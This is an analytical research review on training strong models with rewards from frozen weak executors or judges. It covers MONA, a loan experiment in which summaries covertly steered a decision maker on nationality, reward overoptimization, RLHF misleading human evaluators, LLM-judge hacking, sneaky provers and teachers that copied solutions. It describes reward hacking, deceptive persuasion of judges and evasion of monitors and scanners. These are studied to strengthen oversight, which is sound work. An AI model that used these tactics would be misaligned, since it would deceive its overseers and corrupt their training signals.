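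More generally, if the measured and true rewards match on every result the executor might produce, a plan that raises one also raises the other, and steering is the same as effective advice. The loan experiment therefore shows that freezing the executor gives little protection from a flawed reward, not that rollouts damage otherwise sound training. With the same labels, MONA gave full protection, as far as the swapping test could detect.

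That would be more reassuring if accurate graders were common. In the fictional world of the experiment, nationality does predict how loans perform, so the labels are right about loan performance, but they leave out the designers' wish for decisions that do not use nationality. Many practical graders have this kind of gap. A test suite may check that a program gives the right answers but not that it leaves other people's files alone. Such a grader's scores match what the designers want on most plans, and a strong model has a reason to look for the exceptions.

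Even a perfect grader might not preserve the executor's independent judgement. Suppose the strong model can tell which loans will be repaid, but the executor cannot follow its reasoning. A summary with the right tone would lead the executor to the right decision, while an honest explanation would confuse it and receive less reward. The executor could make every decision in training correctly while only responding to cues. It would be a poor safeguard in unfamiliar cases, where the strong model might be wrong, and the written reasons would no longer explain the decision.

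This is a smaller worry than reward hacking, and the loan experiment did not test it. When the executor can follow the reasoning, a clear explanation should work at least as well as a cue. The risk is greatest on tasks where the strong model's advantage is largest, which is also where its advice is most valuable.

### How reliably the executor has to refuse

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a weak executor still blocks the hacks it would almost never complete. A strong model can get around this limit by giving more detailed instructions, but then it has to spell out the hack in the plan, where a monitor or a human reader may notice it. For example, an attempt to alter the grader's files is fairly visible if the plan has to tell the executor which file to alter and how.

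This argument works for hacks that require deliberate and skilled work, but not for the loan hack, which the executor completed just by reacting to a summary. A single summary can look ordinary, because the difference appears only when someone compares summaries of the same facts for applicants of different nationalities. Since the sentiment has to influence the executor, which is an untrained reader, a person who compared enough summaries would have a reasonable chance of seeing the pattern. But the rollout reward gives no one a reason to make that comparison.

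The commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues who thought the frozen model would need to reject bad subgoals very reliably did agree that incremental steering makes reward hacking easier to detect. How reliable the executor has to be depends on what happens to the reward after a refusal. Suppose a plan contains a bad suggestion, and the executor follows it with probability $q$. Let $H$ be the measured reward if the hack succeeds, $f$ the reward if the executor refuses, and $h$ the reward for an honest plan. The bad suggestion raises the expected reward when

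$$qH + (1-q)f > h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{h-f}{H-f}$$

With illustrative values of $H = 1$ and $h = 0.7$, the threshold changes a great deal with the consequences of refusing:

| What the executor does when it refuses | Reward after refusal | The hack pays if the executor complies more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the suggestion and finishes the task honestly | 0.7 | 0% of the time |
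| Finishes honestly, but with a worse result | 0.5 | 40% of the time |
| Stops, so the task fails | 0 | 70% of the time |
| Stops, and the trainers subtract a penalty | −1 | 85% of the time |

It is sensible for an executor to ignore a bad suggestion and carry on with the task, but this gives the weakest protection during training. The strong model loses no reward when the suggestion fails, so making it raises the expected reward even if the executor rarely complies. An executor that stops and fails the task gives much better protection. Trainers can strengthen this protection by penalizing the strong model for each refusal, but that also gives the model more incentive to disguise its suggestions, and it penalizes honest plans that the executor refuses by mistake.

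Rare compliance at least slows the learning. If the executor ignores the suggestion and finishes honestly 95 per cent of the time, the hack raises the average reward only from 0.7 to 0.715. With pass-or-fail rewards, telling the two plans apart would then take roughly 14,000 rollouts of each, according to the sample-size formula. At 50 per cent compliance, the average rises to 0.85, and about 120 rollouts of each are enough. As before, training can pool this evidence across many tasks.

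The strong model can also vary its wording. If one version of a suggestion gets 5 per cent compliance and another gets 50, training reinforces the second version much more strongly. Developers who measure before training how often an executor refuses bad requests will therefore overestimate its reliability. Its reliability depends on how often it complies with the most effective wording the strong model can find.

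The commenter also argued that once the strong model is deployed without the executor, it will easily steer itself to the bad subgoals it learned to suggest. The executor will no longer be there to refuse, so a hack that succeeded only occasionally in training could succeed much more often. The loan result is consistent with this, because summaries rewarded for their effect on the frozen decision maker also carried nationality into the agent's own decisions. But training also rewarded the agent directly for matching the biased labels in the second step, so the result isn't a clean test of the commenter's claim.

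### Evidence from other experiments

Models do not always learn easily to steer another model. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction environment, which they left out of the main paper because the results were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a price limit, and the winner's reward was the difference between its limit and the price it paid. The team expected ordinary RL to produce collusion, with the agent that had the lower limit letting the other win for a token amount. The agents did try this by telling each other their limits, dropping hints, or encoding a limit in the size of the first bid, and their rewards rose when they coordinated. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits.

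The team attributes the failure to collude to the training set-up, in which both agents were learning at once and the episodes were much longer than in the other experiments. A frozen executor removes the first difficulty, because wording that influences it will keep doing so throughout training. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that a strong model would fail to steer a frozen executor. It does suggest that a model may not learn a rewarded strategy when the training signal is unstable.

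A milder version of the problem occurs in planning systems. Si and colleagues warn that rewarding a planner for one executor's results makes the reward depend heavily on that executor's abilities, which "may introduce false patterns" into the planner. They use two executors, which reduces the problem because a phrase that happens to work only on the novice earns at most half of the available reward. Such a phrase still earns some reward, however, and a plan could also earn reward by triggering a reaction that both executors acquired in their common pretraining.

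Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how far approval can depend on outcomes, using the gridworld where an agent can block a camera. In the data released with the MONA paper, ordinary RL ended with a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent, while the agent trained using MONA with exact approval did not hack and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced exact approval with learned predictions of intended behaviour and hacking, and rewarded the probability of the first minus that of the second. In the best run with calibrated predictions, the agent did not hack either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

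That result gives little reassurance about signals based on outcomes. Heath trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the result to too little optimisation. An agent that usually fails at the task might still use a hack once it became competent. The predictors also learned from examples already labelled as intended or hacked, so the method needs someone who can recognise the hack beforehand. None of the approval methods in the study involved running a frozen executor.

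*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) describes TraceLift, a method closer to the loan experiment. A planner writes its reasoning, and a frozen executor uses it to produce the final answer. The planner's reward depends partly on the *uplift*, which is the executor's chance of success with the reasoning minus its chance without it. A separate reward model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, and this score weights the uplift. The reward model takes the problem and the reasoning as input, but not the executor's output or the verdict on it.

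In a simplified example, an honest piece of reasoning raises the executor's success from 40 to 70 per cent and gets a quality score of 0.9, so its weighted uplift is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A manipulative piece raises success to 90 per cent, but the reward model detects the trick and scores it 0.2, so its weighted uplift is only 0.10. If the reward model misses the trick and also scores it 0.9, its weighted uplift is 0.45, higher than that of the honest reasoning. The strong model can therefore still gain reward by manipulating the executor, unless a judge detects what the executor missed. In the loan experiment, the monitor had the complete summaries and was explicitly told to look for nationality, but it still gave almost no penalties.

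## How a strong model can mislead a weak judge

A strong model trained on preference scores learns to write plans that look good to the judge. Training does not correct the judge's consistent errors. If the judge gives 0.9 to empty plans full of technical vocabulary, as in the exam example, the strong model receives that score for them throughout training. The reward stays the same even if someone later runs such a plan and it fails.

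### Random error, consistent bias and persuasion

Some of a judge's errors are random. It scores one plan too high and the next too low, for no reason that the strong model could exploit. Suppose plans have an average success rate of 0.5, and the judge's score is the true rate $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with a mean of zero. If both are normally distributed, the expected success rate of a plan that scores $s$ is

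$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = 0.5 + (s - 0.5)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, a plan that scores 0.7 succeeds 60 per cent of the time on average, and one that scores 0.9 succeeds 70 per cent. Higher scores overstate a plan's chance of success by more, but a plan with a higher score is still better on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and conclude that noise of this kind could never make true reward fall as the score rises.

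A strong model can mislead a weak judge that has a consistent bias. Suppose a plan with no safeguards has a success rate of 0.4, and the judge scores it at 0.4 and adds 0.05 for every safeguard the plan lists. The first six safeguards each raise the success rate by 0.05, but every later one takes up the executor's time and lowers it by 0.02. At six safeguards, the judge's score and the success rate are both 0.7. At twelve, the score is 1.0 and the success rate is 0.58. The judge's rule was accurate for the plans the strong model wrote at first, but training then led the model to write plans with more than six safeguards, where the rule no longer holds.

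Persuasion differs from an ordinary bias because the strong model shapes the text that causes the judge's error. Developers can measure a bias toward long lists in advance by showing the judge ordinary plans of different lengths, but they can't measure its reaction to an argument that nobody has written yet. More optimisation gives the strong model more chances to find arguments that persuade the judge, and a more capable model should find more persuasive ones.

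Gao and colleagues take their names for these effects from a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Random error produces *regressional* Goodhart, a bias that holds only within a familiar range produces *extremal* Goodhart, and a policy that manipulates the measure produces *adversarial* Goodhart.

### How true reward rises and then falls

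To measure these effects, Gao and colleagues needed far more preference labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used its choices to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

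They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold score is back at its starting value once $d$ is $e$ times as large, or about 2.7 times. A trainer who watches only the small reward model sees no warning, because its score goes on rising.

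Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ stayed almost the same. If $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4 and raises its height from 1.4 to 2.5. A better judge therefore allows more optimisation before further optimisation does harm, but there is still a limit. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not raise the peak in these experiments. It acted like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

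The more capable of two policies did not exploit a weak judge more, which is encouraging. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against a reward model with only 12 million, peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same size. But the team tried only these two policy sizes, and it thinks none of its models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It expects that the fitted curves may fail once models can do this. The experiment therefore covers random error and consistent bias but provides very little evidence about persuasion.

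The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) builds a theory around this point, treating the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves as separate budgets. Much of the earlier theory took the imperfect reward model as given.

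### People as judges

The best-known evidence that a model can learn to persuade its evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model that imitates human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

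Training raised the readers' and programmers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely raised accuracy. Wrong outputs also became more convincing. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output.

| Training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question-answering task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model from chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
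| Passing the two simplest tests of a program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented evidence that sounded more plausible and argued for its wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and its wrong programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, they became more accurate and misled people far less often.

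These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and report major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After they corrected one of the experiments and also switched to a newer model, the hacking disappeared and accuracy rose above 70 per cent. When they left the original text truncation in place but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but the hacking still disappeared.

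Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their comparison covers training reward and accuracy, not how human evaluators would react to the corrected model, and they repeated only one of the three settings. Still, it would be unwise to treat 24 percentage points as the normal effect of training on human approval. The programming result is also limited as evidence about judges, because its training reward came from running tests rather than from anyone's opinion.

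More recent evidence that models can out-argue people doesn't depend on training against a judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could win £1,000.

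Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage to how much information the systems could produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. This is a practical reason for trainers to cap the length of a plan and of any argument attached to it. However, the experiments measured changes of opinion in conversation, while a judge that scores a written plan has a narrower task and never has to reply. A person who changes their mind after reading more information may also have good reasons for doing so.

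### Language models as judges

Persuasive language can sway language-model judges even when nobody has trained a policy against them. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added such language to wrong solutions from six mathematics benchmarks and showed them to 14 language-model judges. All 14 were noticeably susceptible and often gave the wrong solutions higher scores. Combining several rhetorical techniques made the effect larger. Mathematics should be a favourable case for the judge because it can check the reasoning, whereas nobody can check a plan in the same way before carrying it out.

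An optimiser can find such weaknesses without being told to look for them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt to improve the score that a judge gave to the agent's explanations. The judge put a lot of weight on certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate containing them. The boilerplate broke no rules and added no content, but it raised the score. The developers had tuned the judge's own prompt on 15 directories of code, where the judge matched human labels 80 per cent of the time, but on the full suite of 54 repositories it matched them only 51.9 per cent of the time. A judge that performs well in a small trial may therefore be much less accurate in training, even before the strong model starts to exploit it.

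Making the judge stronger doesn't remove the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that judges that reason before scoring produced much better policies than judges that don't, as rated by a stronger reference judge. But with enough training, a policy with 8 billion parameters also found patterns that fooled far more capable judges, including GPT-4.1. A policy stronger than its judge could presumably do the same. The result also means that a high rating from a second, more capable judge doesn't prove the plans have improved.

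*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, policies learned to hack weaker judges faster. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain this, since arithmetic slips were no more common with weaker judges, appearing in 10, 12 and 9 of 40 cases for three judges of increasing size. The study has no clean test of a judge weaker than the policy, because its only judge smaller than the policy came from another family and solved problems about as well as the policy did. It cites other work from 2026 that used a frozen judge weaker than the policy and also found that a weaker judge led to faster hacking.

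#### Judging research plans

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ran the experiment closest to the choice between signals. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in an alignment research project. An untrained copy of the same model scored the plans, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. In a second task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with its own base model as the grader and a stronger Claude model as the expert.

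Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 18 points for the plans and 39 for the stories. Training on the weaker grader's scores raised the expert's scores by about 7 points for the plans and 3 for the stories, or 39 and 8 per cent of those gains. For both tasks, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred updates, as the curves from 2022 would predict.

Those 7 and 3 points are also the best results during training. Ye and Benton had the expert rate the policy every 50 to 100 updates and kept the version from just before the decline. A developer with only the weak grader could not have known when to stop training. The grader was about as capable as the policy, so a weaker grader might have done worse. But the expert was also a language model, and part of the gap may reflect different preferences in the two models.

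Once training had changed the policy, the grader was hard to repair with better instructions. For the stories, Ye and Benton showed the grader fresh examples of the expert's feedback after 350 updates, but its agreement with the expert generally stayed below its initial level. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's complete written assessments worked much better. For the plans, fine-tuning recovered the entire gain with a tenth of the expert's labels. However, fine-tuning means the weak judge is no longer frozen, and it requires an expert whose judgement is more trustworthy than the grader's.

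#### A stronger judge with a weak teacher

Trainers who have no such expert might try to build a stronger judge by having a weak model label pairs of outputs and training a more capable model to predict those labels, hoping it learns the general idea and ignores the mistakes. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with weak teachers of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and students of 8 billion. They trained each student on one of six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested it on the other two in the same category.

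Students often beat their teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other datasets. One student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on the original dataset but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. Another student, trained with a method that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, did well on its own dataset but slightly worse than its weak teacher on a second one. Le and colleagues propose keeping the student's internal representations close to their original state, which gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with this method, one student scored 2.61 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

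The results matter for planners because planners' outputs also drift during training. But Le and colleagues measured only how often the students picked the better of two answers, and did not train a policy against any of the students.

### The case for the judge

Training on a flawed judge's ratings can still produce better results than training on a reward that includes later outcomes. In the coding experiment, MONA beat ordinary RL on held-out tests even though the rater ignored test coverage. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from its agent failing to find them.

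The rater in that experiment had a blind spot, which is less dangerous than a bias. A rater that preferred trivial tests would have taught the MONA agent to write them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge can overlook an important quality without ruining the result, but it didn't test the kind of consistent bias that caused problems in the studies of over-optimisation.

#### Noisy foresight in Camera Dropbox

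In Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in which an agent can block a camera, the agent gains 1 for pushing a block into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A second block offsets up to 100 extra steps, and an episode allows only 50, so an agent that looks far enough ahead always gets more reward by using the hack.

With noisy approval, the agent could still behave as intended if it had a longer *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps whose real rewards count towards an action's value. Training then relied more on those rewards and used approval only for what came after them. But if the horizon covered both blocking the camera and the second score, the agent learned to hack.

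The designers of a gridworld can watch for blocked cameras to find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn the hack. A developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like would see only that measured reward improves as the horizon grows, and would have no obvious reason to stop lengthening it.

#### What the judge still leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA does not address single-step reward hacking. For example, an agent can learn to flatter users by telling them what they already believe, which takes only one reply. They still consider this an easier problem than multi-step reward hacking, because a single step is usually easier to inspect.

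In one hypothetical case from the MONA paper, an agent whose task is to make money begins to send out malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If developers train the agent against that scanner with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner no longer recognises it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make it look more useful to the overseer. This protection holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

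The argument is weaker for plans in one respect. A persuasive plan is a single step, but the judge has already inspected it and misjudged it. Still, the whole deception is in one document, so a more careful reader can return to it later with more time and better tools, and can compare it with other plans for the same task. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the problem lay partly in how the executor reacted.

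#### Learned approval in a small pilot

Heath's experiment with learned approval in the same gridworld ended with no hacking but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour. It is a small, unreviewed pilot from March 2026, and Heath did not repeat the training runs for ordinary RL and exact approval.

The learned judge consisted of simple classifiers trained on 512 examples, and the agent trained for 1,536 steps at a horizon of one. The agent's average return was −0.363. If the original step penalty applied, an agent that took all 50 steps without scoring would have received −0.5, so this agent had learned very little. Heath points out that the judge may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Most configurations had only one run.

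### Training for answers that a weak judge can check

One way to protect a weak judge is to train the strong model to write in a form that the judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, do this with a game between three models, played over several rounds:

1. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
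2. A *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A *sneaky prover* learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains again, now with the sneaky prover's best attempts among its examples.

The sneaky prover is meant to find persuasive tricks before they can do harm. Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is skilled at misleading people.

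Requiring one model to be both correct and easy to check lowers its accuracy, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's answer so that a weaker verifier can check it. The paper proves that the game's stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator's output is checkable and faithful to the solver's answer. In its experiments, training was stable and the tax disappeared.

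The basic idea has held up so far, although the original design has needed fixes. In the exam example, the judge marked down an ingenious plan because it could not follow it. A translator could turn such a plan into steps that the judge understands. However, the verifier learns from solutions already labelled as correct or incorrect, and few plans come with such labels. Trainers could label plans by running them, but the verifier would then learn to accept whatever the grader rewards, including successful hacks.

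A different approach requires less of the weak model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answer, and the strong model revises it. With comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 71.67 to 75 per cent on 60 competition mathematics problems, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test, another pair of models improved from 61.61 to 72.11 per cent.

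Some of the second gain probably comes from having another try, since the strong model used for comparison answered only once. Even with comments chosen because they had previously spoiled a correct answer, the strong model scored 68.29 per cent. On a set of graduate-level science questions with 16 attempts each, it did slightly worse with such comments than with none. Jin and colleagues therefore filter the comments before training on them and keep one only if the revised answer is correct, so the weak critic doesn't have to judge answers reliably, but something else does.

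## Experiments that reward a model for another model's success

Several research groups have trained one model by rewarding it for how well a second model does with its output. Most of them wanted to raise benchmark scores, not to contain an untrusted model, and the helping model is often smaller than the other or the same size. Their results still show whether a model can learn from this reward, what it does to earn it, and whether its help is also useful to a different partner. They are weaker evidence on whether rewarding a judge's opinion would have worked as well, because few of the experiments tried it.

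### Advice scored by the finished work

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to critique code, using a method called CTRL. A generator model writes a program for a competition problem. The critic reads the problem and the program, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The generator revises its program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise. This is a rollout reward with one run per critique. Both models started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, and only the critic was trained.

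In the first, supervised stage of training, the critic wrote critiques using hints about how the program had performed in tests, then learned to produce the same critiques without the hints. The second stage was reinforcement learning on the revised programs. Nearly all the improvement in the critic's verdicts came from the supervised stage. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, a combined measure of how well it recognised correct and incorrect programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning added only another 0.5. The critic's advice became more useful mainly through reinforcement learning, as the table shows in percentages of all problems.

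| Critic | Correct after one revision | Wrong programs put right | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After supervised training | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Learning to recognise mistakes made the critic a better judge but did not make its advice more useful overall. The advice fixed more programs but also broke more, and this changed only when the critic's reward depended on the revised program.

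The last column matters most when the generator revises its program repeatedly. Xie and colleagues model this as a chain in which each round puts a wrong program right with probability $p_{cw}$ and leaves a right one intact with probability $p_{cc}$. If these probabilities stayed constant, the share $P$ of correct programs would stop changing when repairs and damage balanced:

$$(1-P)\,p_{cw} = P\,(1-p_{cc}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{p_{cw}}{p_{cw} + 1 - p_{cc}}$$

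For the supervised critic, the table implies that $p_{cw}$ is about 0.04 and $p_{cc}$ about 0.62, which gives a long-run share of 9 per cent. For the critic trained by reinforcement learning, they are about 0.05 and 0.89, which gives 32 per cent, mostly because this critic spoils fewer correct programs. Its share after five rounds was 16.2 per cent, below the 22 per cent the chain predicts, probably because the problems still unsolved after a few rounds are the hardest ones.

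The procedure resembles the LessWrong proposal in which a weak model revises its own draft, except that CTRL rewards the final result instead of the improvement over the draft. This difference has no effect here because CTRL compares several critiques of the same draft.

Credit assignment was difficult, probably because the reward depended on another model's work. Xie and colleagues first tried using a separate network to predict each critique's quality, but its estimates were noisy and training was unstable. They got better results by comparing critiques within a group.

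Programs revised on CTRL's advice were also more likely to run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6 per cent of them did so, compared with 10.5 per cent of the original programs and 8.9 per cent of those revised on GPT-4o's advice. The trained critic tended to recommend larger rewrites, and the paper suggests that the resulting programs were more comprehensive but slower. Accuracy still rose from 30.5 to 33.2 per cent, so this doesn't look like reward hacking, but it does show that a critic's tendencies can change the executor's work in ways the designers did not ask for.

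#### Small advisers for large models

*How to Train Your Advisor* applies the same kind of reward to a wider range of tasks, with small Qwen models as advisers and commercial models that can only be queried as executors. On complicated tasks, the executor first makes an attempt without advice, which gives the adviser something to correct and limits the harm from bad advice. The table shows the results for the executors used in training.

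| Task and executor | Executor alone | With an untrained adviser | With a trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% correct | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Translation from Kalamang, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 points | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% solved in 19.1 steps | 52.6% in 13.7 steps | 61.2% in 14.4 steps |

Kalamang is a language with very little written material. The translation score measures similarity to a reference translation. The tax test contained only 25 different problems, so the gain is less certain than its size suggests.

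Untrained advisers hurt performance on two of the three tasks. On the software repairs, the untrained adviser saved more than five steps per task, but the executor solved fewer tasks. The trained adviser, which was rewarded for both correctness and speed, kept most of that saving with no loss of accuracy. Among other things, it learned to recommend searching files for relevant text instead of listing directories, which is ordinary good advice.

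An adviser needs knowledge that the executor lacks. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter adviser did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. This limit should matter less when the adviser is the more capable model, although a strong adviser may still have knowledge that its executor cannot use.

Trainers who have access to the executor's parameters could train it directly. In one translation experiment, a 3-billion-parameter adviser raised the score of a frozen 7-billion-parameter executor from 31.2 to 39.0, about 70 per cent of the gain from direct reinforcement learning on the executor, which raised the score to 42.4. Developers who keep the executor frozen because they trust it would presumably accept a smaller gain, but one small experiment on one task can't establish how much smaller it usually is.

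### Explanations scored by a student's probabilities

Running the second model can take a lot of compute. When trainers already have the right answer, they can reduce this by measuring the probability the second model gives that answer after reading the help. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) trains a teacher this way. The teacher sees a question and its correct solution and writes an explanation that connects them. A frozen student reads the question and the explanation, and the trainers look up the probability it gives to each word fragment of the solution. Both models have 7 billion parameters.

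Because the student doesn't write anything, its performance has no randomness to average out, and even a poor explanation gets a graded score instead of just failing. Generating text took more than 90 per cent of the training time, so scoring it with the student added little time.

The reward has two parts:

$$r = r^{SS} - \lambda\, r^{KL}$$

The term $r^{SS}$ is the average log probability that the student assigns to the fragments of the solution, plus a weighted term for the least likely fragment. The term $r^{KL}$ measures how much the teacher's predictions for each fragment of the explanation, given the solution, differ from the student's, given only the question and the explanation so far. It includes an extra term for the fragment where the predictions differ most. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the $r^{KL}$ penalty counts.

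The penalty is meant to stop the teacher from copying the solution into its explanation. Suppose the student gives each fragment of the solution a probability of 0.5 without help, 0.9 after a good explanation, and 0.99 after an "explanation" that contains the solution. The logarithms are about −0.69, −0.11 and −0.01, so copying gets the highest $r^{SS}$. But a student that has seen only the question would give the copied text a low probability, and $r^{KL}$ penalises this.

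When Cetin and colleagues removed the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution. They then trained new students on explanations from each version of the teacher and tested them on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training material for the 7-billion-parameter student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.17 |
| Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, edited by another model | 46.60 |
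| Explanations from the teacher with the complete reward | 49.50 |
| The same, without the penalty $r^{KL}$ | 34.10 |
| The same, without the extra terms for the worst fragment | 47.43 |

This is a clear case of a teacher exploiting a reaction that a frozen student already had, much as the loan summaries exploited the frozen decision maker's reaction to sentiment. Repeating the solution earned a high reward because pretrained models tend to predict repetition, but students trained on the result ended up worse than they started. When the reward lacked the terms for the worst fragment, the teacher exploited it in a milder way, by writing repetitive explanations almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's, which diluted the penalty for the few difficult steps.

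Both tricks were easy to find because someone could read the explanations and had an independent measure of how much students learned. The penalty used as a remedy depends on whether the explanation makes sense as a continuation of the question, not on how well the student then predicts the solution, so it is more like a judge's opinion of the text than a measure of success. In this experiment, the model learned nothing useful from the reward based on the second model's success until this check on the text was added.

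Before any reinforcement learning, the complete reward was a good predictor of how well an explanation would teach. Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations for each question, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89. But nobody had optimised those explanations against the reward, and the experiment without the penalty shows how quickly optimisation can undermine part of such a measure.

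### Questions scored by what a student learns

A helper can also earn its reward from a student's progress, measured before and after the student trains on the helper's material. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines learning progress as

$$LP(\theta', \theta) = m(\theta') - m(\theta)$$

where $m$ is the student's performance and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are its parameters before and after a teaching action. A lesson that makes the student worse therefore lowers the teacher's reward.

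Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, use this idea to help a language model with mathematics problems that it failed in all 128 of its attempts. Training directly on such problems teaches it very little, because there is almost no success to reinforce. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a teacher and a student:

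1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 practice questions, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the questions for 10 updates.
3. The copy then attempts a sample of 64 of the hard problems.
4. The teacher's reward for the set is the copy's accuracy minus the original student's.
5. The student returns to its earlier state, unless the recent rewards are high enough for the trainers to keep the improved copy.

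The teacher never sees the hard problems. It learns about them only through the student's gains.

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues used the same procedure to train a second kind of teacher with an *intrinsic* reward. This reward favours questions of moderate difficulty for the student, on the theory that a student learns most from questions it can sometimes answer. It is a proxy for usefulness because it uses no hard problems and no measure of progress. It also does not depend on a model's opinion of whether the questions look helpful.

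Student models trained on SOAR's best questions improved much more than those trained only on the hard problems. On problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, students trained only on the hard problems solved 9.6 per cent at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised that share by 9.3 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from 6,750 real training problems. Sampling four times as many attempts at the hard problems during training raised it by only 2.8 points. On HARP, another competition collection, SOAR's questions raised the share by 4.2 points.

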